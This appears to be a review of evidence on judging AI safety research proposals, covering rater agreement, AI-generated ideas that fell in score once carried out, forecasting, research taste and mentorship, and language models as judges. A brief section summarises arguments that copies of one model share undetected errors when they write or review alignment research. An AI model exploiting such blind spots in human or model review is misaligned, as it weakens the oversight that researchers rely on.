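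In December 2025, before building TASTE, the team used a different setup to generate 40 proposals. It entered its two favourites anonymously in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One finished last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are weak evidence, but the result shows that one group's favourites can look ordinary or worse to other judges.

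### Agreement on arguments

Judging a safety proposal partly means judging an argument, for example that a certain kind of failure is likely. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) studied this skill separately in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short position texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and other subjects where no experiment can settle the question. They assume that people can agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion.

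Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much the position depends on the point under attack, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. A decisive attack on a side issue has high strength and low centrality. Raters also scored correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the critique kept to a single issue, and then gave an overall score.

Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement between two raters as a weighted average of the differences between their marks. The overall score gets half the weight. Centrality multiplied by strength gets a fifth, because raters often could not tell whether a critique was a weak attack on a central point or a strong attack on a minor one. The other marks share the rest. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and three colleagues who each rated between 103 and 209 of them differed from Cooper's first ratings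 by 0.14 to 0.16 on average.

In a closer test, four people rated 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the meetings and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters, and only three stayed large. Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

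Agreement looks higher in these figures than in the TASTE figures, but the test was easier. Each person's own ratings counted toward the final average, and there was no second group to check whether the meetings had brought the raters closer to anyone who wasn't there. Many of the critiques were also plainly bad (the average overall score was only a little over 0.3), which makes agreement easier.

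Still, there is good reason to expect more agreement on arguments, because the whole argument is on the page and rating it doesn't require guessing how an experiment will turn out. The raters' most persistent disagreements were mostly about what a text meant, which better writing can fix. A funder might therefore get more consistent scores by asking reviewers to rate the case for a project separately from its chance of success.

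Epoch AI describes a newer version of the dataset, maintained at Redwood Research, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings, which makes larger tests possible. Researchers would still have to compare the ratings with something outside the dataset to show whether good judges of arguments are also good at picking research.

### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura called for, in which projects go ahead whatever their scores. It used research ideas that experts had already rated for an earlier study. Some ideas came from human researchers and the others from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics that included safety, bias and factual accuracy.

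The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and a random draw decided which idea they got. Nineteen received an idea written by a human and 24 received one written by an AI, without being told which. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

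The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures when reviewers judged the proposals, but lower on all four after researchers had carried them out. The most secure finding is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. The reversal is less certain. If each review counts as a separate piece of evidence, the human ideas finished significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each project, none of the final differences was significant.

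Differences in effort might explain some of the gap, since people working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average and those working on AI ideas spent 94. However, reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely and written code of equal quality. The people assigned AI ideas also said they knew their topics slightly better.

### Why the ratings changed

Reviewers of an idea often scored it on the assumption that it would work, and some said that their enthusiasm depended on the results. Nearly all reviewers of finished projects considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed problems that reviewers had seldom raised about the ideas, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements.

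AI ideas also included plans that were hard to carry out. Six called for people to evaluate the results, in some cases native speakers of several languages. This made at least one idea more exciting to reviewers, but the researchers who ran these projects used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The main result is the same without these six ideas, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the fall.

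A reviewer who reads only the proposal can therefore reward ambition that took the writer no effort. Human researchers who propose an experiment are usually restrained by some idea of what it would be like to run. Language models can describe an impressive study without that restraint, which may be why their ideas' ratings fell more when someone carried them out. Newer models may be better at this, but the problem is relevant to TASTE, where every proposal came from a model. Overrating all AI proposals equally would not affect researchers' preferences between them, but overrating the most ambitious ones would bias those preferences in a consistent way, and other researchers may well agree with them.

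### Whether good ideas became good projects

A comparison of averages shows that reviewers misjudged AI ideas as a group. It doesn't show whether they could tell the better ideas from the worse ones within each group. For that, Si and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the scores before and after execution:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas (24) | 0.08 | −0.39 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
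| Human ideas (19) | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.12 |

Combining the two groups' overall figures gives a correlation of almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to 0.3. The correlation for excitement about AI ideas is negative, but its interval just includes zero, and it is the most extreme of eight correlations.

These results are discouraging, but they don't rule out real skill among reviewers. If the average scores before and after execution each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which is about the highest value consistent with the data. Range restriction is a weaker explanation here than in studies of funded grants, because the ideas to be carried out were chosen at random rather than for their high scores. The study's 43 projects were enough to detect a drop of nearly two points in AI ideas' scores, but too few to measure how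 well reviewers rank ideas. Each project took about 100 hours of skilled work, so a study several times larger would be expensive.

The outcome in this study is another early judgment, because the reviewers saw what the researchers had found but not whether anyone later used it. They gave low scores to methods that failed to beat existing ones. In safety research, a careful demonstration that a popular defence does not work can be worth more than a small improvement, but it would get a low score under this approach. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, too few to analyse separately.

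### Forecasting results

Experts do much better at predicting the results of experiments. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this in a 2018 study. Thousands of online workers earned money or points for pressing keys, under various incentives. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts how hard people had worked under three of the incentives and asked them to predict the effort under 15 others.

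The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. As a group, experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Funders mainly need a ranking, so this is a reason to test whether senior reviewers are worth their extra cost.

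Forecasts about replications can be checked against a yes-or-no outcome. In another study from 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples. Thirteen (62 percent) again found a significant effect in the same direction. Before the results were known, other researchers estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey and then bet on the outcomes in a prediction market. The rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.76 for the survey and 0.84 for the market prices. With only 21 studies, the 95 percent interval for the market correlation is wide, from about 0.64 to 0.93, but even its lower end is far above the correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between review scores and citations among accepted ICLR papers.

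The forecasters had advantages over a grant reviewer. They could check the original result for well-known warning signs, such as a surprising effect from a small sample with a p-value just under 0.05. A proposal has no result to check. The replication teams had also defined success in advance, whereas people who agree on every fact about a safety project can still disagree about whether it mattered.

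The biggest difference is that predicting whether a finding will matter involves more future events than predicting whether an effect will replicate. Replication depends mainly on whether the effect is real and how well the new team runs the experiment. Whether a finding matters also depends on what other researchers do next, which systems companies build and whether anyone has a reason to use the result. For example, readers of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences could not have predicted the release of ChatGPT from its data.

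A result that replicates can still be useless, and a failed replication can be useful because it may stop a field from building on a mistake. Predicting replication therefore can't replace judging importance, but it could help with part of that judgment. A project's expected value depends on the chance of each possible result and on what that result would be worth. Most reviewers' scores mix the two. A fellowship could instead ask reviewers for the probability that a project's main experiment will find what its author expects, and separately for the value of the project if it does and if it doesn't. Reviewers could check their probabilities against the results within months and learn how accurate they are on the part of the judgment that has a definite answer.

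## Research taste in people and how it is trained

Research taste, as researchers use the term, includes both predicting what an experiment will find and judging what the finding would be worth. LessWrong's *Research Taste* (2025) defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, defines it more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the term much more broadly in a series of posts that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). He means the judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to pursue and which finding to put first in the paper.

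On the broad definition, taste includes several skills, and one person could be much better at some than at others. Choosing a problem means judging whether the answer would matter and whether someone could find it. Predicting an experiment's result requires only a good sense of how the system behaves. A researcher may also sense which approach will work without being able to say why, or know when to give up on one that won't.

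Researchers get much more practice at some of these skills than at others. If a researcher makes the right call 60 percent of the time, and guessing would be right half the time, it takes about 190 calls to have a good chance of distinguishing that skill from luck. Someone who predicts the results of five experiments a week will make that many in nine months, but someone who starts three projects a year will need more than 60 years. Olah thinks this shortage of feedback is the main reason taste is hard to develop.

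### Advice from practitioners

The best-known advice on choosing problems is "You and Your Research", a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming. At Bell Labs, Hamming asked colleagues over lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel doesn't meet that standard, even though it would have enormous consequences, because nobody knows how to start on it.

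Olah focuses more on how people learn to choose research problems. The main exercise is to write down a list of research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. A mentor's rating is less informative than trying the idea, but it takes minutes instead of months. Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try ideas you have had, since active researchers have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue. Other exercises include asking researchers how they pick problems and considering how your own community's taste has been wrong in the last few years.

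Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and needs a lot of data. Researchers get that data slowly from doing research and faster from mentors. Nanda recommends that they predict a mentor's answer before asking a question, then work out what the mentor knew that they didn't. In Nanda's account, taste requires both intuition and the technical knowledge to explain or overrule a gut feeling.

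Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, addresses the order of work within a project. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to do the easy parts first, then find that the hard part was impossible and throw the rest away. Steinhardt now recommends starting with whatever is likely to fail soonest. If a task takes time t, has a chance p of succeeding, and is equally likely to fail at any moment, then

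failure rate = −ln(p) ÷ t.

Tasks with the highest failure rate per hour should come first. For example, a project might need a 12-hour calculation with a 90 percent chance of success and a 2-hour test with a 65 percent chance. Their failure rates are about 0.009 and 0.215 per hour, so the test should come first. If it fails, the researcher has saved the 12 hours the calculation would have taken.

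If failures show up only at the end of a task, the right quantity to sort by is (1 − p) ÷ t. (Steinhardt says this case requires comparing every possible order, but sorting is enough if the tasks are independent.) The probabilities are guesses in either case, so the method still depends on a sense of what is likely to work. It also doesn't help decide whether the project is worth doing.

### Where the advice conflicts

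Practitioners disagree most about whether to follow mentors' advice. In a reply included in Olah's note, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy says most of his research mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and most of his best work began as ideas that everyone called useless or uninteresting. Another researcher, Sergey Gorbunov, advises students not to listen to established researchers at all. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias.

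The bias could easily explain Szegedy's experience. Suppose mentors like ten of 100 ideas and dismiss the other 90. If three of the liked ideas and five of the dismissed ones would succeed, most successes would come from dismissed ideas, even though a liked idea would be more than five times as likely to succeed.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust feelings. Nanda thinks experienced researchers' gut feelings about a direction are often right. Steinhardt treats pessimism about an approach as a reason to look for proof that it can't work, not as a reason to drop it. His reason is that a failed experiment may have tested only one of many ways to carry out the same idea. Olah advises against working on a problem you find important but not exciting, because you will be much less effective. Hamming, by contrast, put importance first in his lunchtime questions.

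To decide when to stop a line of work, Olah suggests taking a week or two every year or two to ask what you would work on if you were starting from scratch. Steinhardt would start looking for reasons to rule out an approach at the beginning and keep looking throughout. Nanda recommends having enough conviction to get through setbacks and pausing regularly for doubt, but says it is far from settled when to persist and when to change direction.

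All of this advice rests on personal testimony. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting the method, then finished a project every four months. He acknowledges that other changes contributed. Olah calls his note on the exercises rough and says they seem to have helped the occasional person.

### When intuition becomes reliable

Research on expertise offers a way to check some of these claims. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) was written by Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

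Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a pattern from memory. This works only if the cues reliably indicate what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some nurses there could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

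People can learn from imperfect cues. Poker players, for example, can become skilled although they often lose good bets. But practice doesn't help if there is nothing to learn. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of long-term political forecasting, where experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examination spread the disease and the hunches kept coming true.

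People also cannot tell by introspection whether their intuition is skilled. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. Nanda's *My Research Process* similarly warns that, to a researcher, not being sceptical enough just feels like doing research.

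Expertise also tends to be uneven across tasks. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. A senior safety researcher who interviews fellowship applicants does both research and selection, and a strong research record is little evidence of skill at choosing people.

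### Which judgments in safety research get good feedback

Safety researchers make some judgments that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions and others that clearly don't:

| Judgment | Typical wait for feedback | Form of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to training reduce harmful answers on a test? | Hours or days | A measurement |
| Will the result hold on another model? | Days or weeks | A measurement |
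| Will the project lead to a published paper? | Months | Reviewers' opinions |
| Will other researchers build on it? | Years | Citations and later work |
| Will the agenda reduce risk from future systems? | Years, or never | No agreed measure |

Small experiments are best for training research taste because researchers can run many of them, the results come quickly, and similar models often behave in similar ways. But someone who has spent two years learning how one generation of models responds to training may have to relearn part of it for the next.

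Judgments about whole agendas meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. The AI systems these agendas are meant for don't exist yet, so nobody can check which features of today's research predict usefulness later. A researcher also sees only a few agendas succeed or fail in a career. A strong feeling that one agenda is more promising than another is therefore weak evidence, even when it comes from someone with excellent intuitions about experiments. People can still choose between agendas by giving explicit arguments and criticising each other's, because Kahneman and Klein's objection is to judgments that rest on experience nobody has had.

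Some claims behind an agenda can be tested sooner. If an agenda relies on a pattern continuing in larger models, researchers can check this on the next model, as happened with most of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize. Nanda recommends breaking the question of what would make advanced AI safer into near-term steps. This gives researchers more feedback on each step, but not on whether the steps together reduce risk.

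Feedback from people is quick but can mislead in the same way as the physician's examinations, because a senior researcher's enthusiasm for a topic helps produce the papers that seem to confirm it. Similarly, a student who learns to predict a mentor's answers well also learns the mentor's mistakes.

Researchers who give up on a project usually get no feedback on that decision, because nobody learns what the project would have found. One exception is when someone else later finishes a similar project, so Olah's advice to watch other people try your ideas is especially useful for learning when to stop.

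### Short courses in forecasting

Researchers have run large randomised experiments on whether training improves predictions, though the questions were about world politics. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-year tournament with 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training or none, and to forecast alone or in groups. The most effective course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

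The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, on which answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These were the average scores in the second year, by when people made their forecasts:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
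| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed a forecasting tournament for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Training helped people working alone throughout the life of a question, but it made a clear difference for teams only in the middle period. The results may understate the benefit, because some forecasters counted as untrained had taken a different course the year before.

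This is an impressive gain from an hour of training, but it closed only between a tenth and a fifth of the gap between untrained people working alone and the superforecasters. The superforecasters were the best performers from the first year, whom the organisers put together in elite teams. They kept their lead in the second year, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky in the first. The tournament can't show how much of their later success came from talent and how much from working with each other, because it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams.

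Chang and colleagues also found that people who answered more questions were more accurate. But participants chose how many to answer, so those who answered more may have been keener to begin with. In earlier experiments reviewed in the same paper, telling people about biases did little by itself, and feedback on their own judgments helped more.

The results also qualify Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasting. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and people showed real and lasting skill at forecasting that far ahead. How far ahead people forecast may therefore matter as much as the subject.

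For research taste, the experiments support training people to predict results that arrive within a few months. They offer no direct evidence about training people to choose problems, because the tournament organisers wrote the questions and forecasters only had to answer them.

### Mentors and their students

The students of exceptional scientists do unusually well, as we would expect if taste passes from mentor to student. But exceptional scientists also attract exceptional students. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi tried to separate these two explanations in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

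Ma and colleagues compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but who had matched them up to that point on 11 characteristics, including citations, number of students and university rank. If students choose mentors by reputation, both groups should have attracted equally good students. The researchers counted only those students of future prizewinners who graduated before the prize.

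Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. Adjusting for other differences between the students and mentors reduced these figures to 2.1 and 1.4. The two groups had taken their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests employers saw them as equally promising.

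For about ten years after graduation, students of the future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other students, but they later overtook them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the comparison is conservative, since the students of prizewinners succeeded despite a slower start. But the early gap might also mean that the groups differed from the beginning. Students who care more about deep problems than quick papers may seek out mentors who feel the same, and neither reputation nor first jobs would reveal this difference.

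Some evidence suggests that students choose in this way. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* cites interviews by Harriet Zuckerman, who found that most American Nobel laureates had chosen their mentors quite selectively. Many had worked under another laureate, usually before either had won. If good taste includes recognising it in others, matching mentors by their public records can't remove the problem.

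Prizes are also a poor outcome measure here, because a famous mentor can recommend former students for them. Restricting the comparison to students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize does not rule this out, since those students may still have won their prizes after the mentor became famous. The difference in citations was smaller, about twofold before adjustment.

Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were nearly 80 percent lower for students who wrote all their papers with their mentors than for those who wrote none with them (a difference of 1.5 in log odds). This fits the idea that good mentors pass on a way of choosing problems as well as a set of problems, though stronger students may just become independent sooner. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, says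 in Kellogg Insight that this unspoken knowledge passes best face to face, but the study did not test that.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among 18,856 biomedical researchers, postdoctoral mentors mattered more for later success than graduate supervisors. Researchers who combined ideas from both also did better. The selection problem may be worse here, because postdoctoral mentors can choose people who have already shown their ability.

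Studies of mentoring in general find smaller effects. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies that found an average correlation of 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success. A few mentors could still have a large effect, because most mentors are not future prizewinners and academic success is not the same as research taste.

Ma and colleagues say that randomly assigning students to mentors would be impossible because it could harm students' careers. As a milder alternative, a fellowship could draw lots when a mentor has room for only one of several applicants they consider equally good, and later compare the winner with the others.

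### Learning on the job or selecting for taste

People who run AI safety fellowships have to decide how much research taste to look for in applicants. In a public exchange in 2025, a staff member at the MATS fellowship said its standard had risen with every cohort. A critic from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied that the typical fellow had obviously become worse and that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. The staff member thought that claim was wrong but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, and considered this an improvement.

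The two disagreed less about taste than this suggests. The MATS staff member said that most of the technical mentors the critic admired look for research ability and think that taste and strategy can be learned on the job. The critic agreed that they often can, but mainly objected to recruiting people who don't care much about the risk, assuming that they won't go on to learn which work would reduce it. A MATS mentor who joined the discussion wanted people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works instead, and had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without pressure to produce anything visible.

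MATS's figures don't settle the argument. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, but a larger pool of applicants would lower the rate whether or not the best of them had improved. Mentors' ratings of fellows also rose, but the critic suggested that newer mentors mainly want machine-learning skill and are getting it. Tracking each mentor's ratings over time could test this explanation.

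The forecasting evidence suggests that selection and training both work. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 participants in the same tournament, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork all predicted accuracy. But a fellowship offers much less practice at choosing problems than the tournament did at forecasting. In three months, a fellow typically works on one project, and the mentor may have picked the topic. Fellows can learn a lot about running experiments in that time, but learning to choose projects will mostly have to come later.

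A fellowship could measure how much taste its fellows acquire by giving a test such as MATS's research-taste exercise, at the start and again at the end, to both fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. The graders should not know who wrote each answer or when. Even then, an improvement might only show that fellows had learned to think like the graders.

### Keeping score of predictions

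Researchers can write down predictions before each experiment without a mentor, and the results give them feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nanda recommends this, and a simple version takes a few minutes. The researcher writes a statement that will turn out clearly true or false, the probability that it is true, and a sentence of reasoning. After the experiment, they record the result and the squared error, as for a Brier score.

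Suppose someone is trying to make a model more honest and records these five predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie detector trained on one set of questions catches 80% of lies in another | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Training on 500 examples halves the rate of false claims | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The same training works on a second model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
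| The improvement lasts through long conversations | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| A much smaller model improves as much | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The average, 0.188, is the Brier score on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Two of the five predictions came true, so answering 40 percent every time would have scored 0.24. Relative to that baseline, the researcher's skill score is about 0.22, but five predictions are far too few to make it reliable. To check whether events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, the researcher needs at least 25 such predictions, and even then the standard error is eight percentage points.

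The written reasons are useful sooner. The biggest error here was about the lie detector, and the researcher can reread them to see whether the mistake was to expect the two sets of questions to be similar or to overlook a flaw in the training data.

You can also score well by running experiments whose results are obvious in advance. One safeguard is to have a colleague predict the same results independently, since easy questions will raise both scores equally. Another is to write down what you would do next if the prediction came true and if it didn't, which also gives you a little practice at choosing experiments. If both answers are the same, the experiment may not be worth running.

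No controlled trial seems to have tested this exercise on researchers. The forecasting experiments and the earlier work on feedback suggest that it is more likely to work than most advice about taste, at least for judgments with quick and definite results. To practice choosing problems, a researcher can use the same log to predict which newly announced projects other people will still be building on in two years. This provides far more cases than the researcher's own projects, though the results come slowly and depend partly on fashion.

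## AI models as judges of research

Language models can write research proposals much faster than people can read them. For the TASTE experiment, one model wrote 3,600 proposals, and safety researchers scored 135 of them. As models take on more safety research, the proposals that people don't have time to read will still need to be judged, and another model is the obvious candidate. Even a weak judge could help, since it would find more of the best projects than random selection would. But a model that judges thousands of proposals repeats the same mistakes across all of them, and those mistakes may be hard to identify.

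### Work that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can check and agree on the result of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are worrying when human judgment of them is systematically wrong, and the paper gives deciding which research directions deserve resources as an example.

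Other sciences have had the same problem and recovered from it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this kind of correction. They can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, then judge how well the results apply to the real system. If they are too optimistic, they may discover the mistake only after someone has deployed the system.

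Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human mistakes, even if the models aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Models also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and reviewers with more papers to read have less time for each one. Copies of one model share their errors too, so ten papers that rest on the same false assumption may look like ten independent pieces of evidence. Copies used as judges also share errors, so averaging the scores of ten copies removes far fewer errors than averaging those of ten people.

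The argument is mostly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. But if the argument is right, developers need some source of right answers beyond asking people which proposals they approve of to train a good judge of safety research.

### Learning from citations

Citations are the most plentiful source of data for training models to judge research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which of two papers had more citations. They used 2.1 million preprints from before 2025, mostly in computer science, mathematics and physics, and matched papers by field and date to make 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. For each pair, the model read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. It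 did this several times per pair, scoring 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and the training made answers that scored above the average for that pair more likely.

The researchers tested each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. These are the results for their best judge, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

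| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Under this rule, a model that guesses at random for every answer scores 25 percent, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. A model that guesses once per pair and repeats that guess scores 50 percent. Some of the largest gains in the paper are therefore partly gains in consistency. The smallest model rose from 5.3 to 61.9 percent, and its low starting score must have come largely from inconsistent answers, since it is unlikely to have preferred the wrong paper in nearly every pair.

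OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent on the first test with no special training. The trained judge scored 82.7 percent, but with 1,000 pairs that gap is too small to tell which is better. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 87.5 percent to the trained judge's 83.5. Citation training can make a small model about as good as a much stronger one, but these results don't show that it produces a better judge than the strongest existing models.

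The 88.5 percent for review scores is suspiciously high. If ICLR's reviews are about as reliable as those in the NeurIPS experiments, even a judge that knew exactly what reviewers think of each paper on average would correctly predict which paper scored higher in only about 77 percent of randomly chosen pairs. So the pairs probably had large gaps between their scores, or the models had already seen some of the reviews, which are public.

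### Harder tests of citation forecasting

In another test, models without task-specific training faced a much harder task and did much worse. The test ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how fast they gained citations over 15 months. All the papers were on one narrow subject, using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. Models read a description of each paper's main idea, without its results, and compared the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all leading models in 2025, were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, whichever of three prompts they got.

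A test with 38 papers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, so the models may have had some skill. They also had less information than in Tong and colleagues' test. All the papers had at least 20 citations and covered the same subject, so the models couldn't use a subject's popularity to rank them. The models also couldn't see how well each idea had worked, which the abstracts in Tong and colleagues' test often report. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the papers' introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, the correlation between its ranking and the true ranking rose to 0.525.

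A judge that reads abstracts is closer to a conference reviewer than to a grant panel. Tong and colleagues checked whether their judge relied only on popular subjects or famous authors. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs with closely matched topics and on pairs linked to the same academic.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, forecast citation counts instead of comparing pairs. They collected 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and predicted how many citations each would get in its first year. Most of their forecasts came from statistical models rather than a language model's opinion. Forecasts based only on the title and abstract had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the real counts. Those based only on the record of the authors and of the papers they cited had a correlation of 0.37. The best method, which an AI agent found by trying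 forecasting strategies for up to 12 hours, reached 0.53.

A correlation of 0.53 is equivalent to putting about 68 percent of random pairs in the right order. Tong and colleagues' figure of 83 percent is much higher, but it leaves out close calls, so the two methods may be similarly good. For a funder, 68 percent is probably the more realistic figure, since real proposals don't arrive in pairs with a clear winner.

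### Predicting which idea will work

Experimental results are a more direct test of an idea than citations. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. One pair, for example, consists of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for relevant earlier papers. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 51 percent for the untrained version. (This test also required the right answer in both orders, so 51 percent may be better than guessing.)

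They also recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 difficult pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be the best on each topic gave 60 percent.

The result is better evidence about the experts than about the model. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between NeurIPS reviewers. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it. So on these pairs, the experts agreed only slightly more than chance about what would work. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

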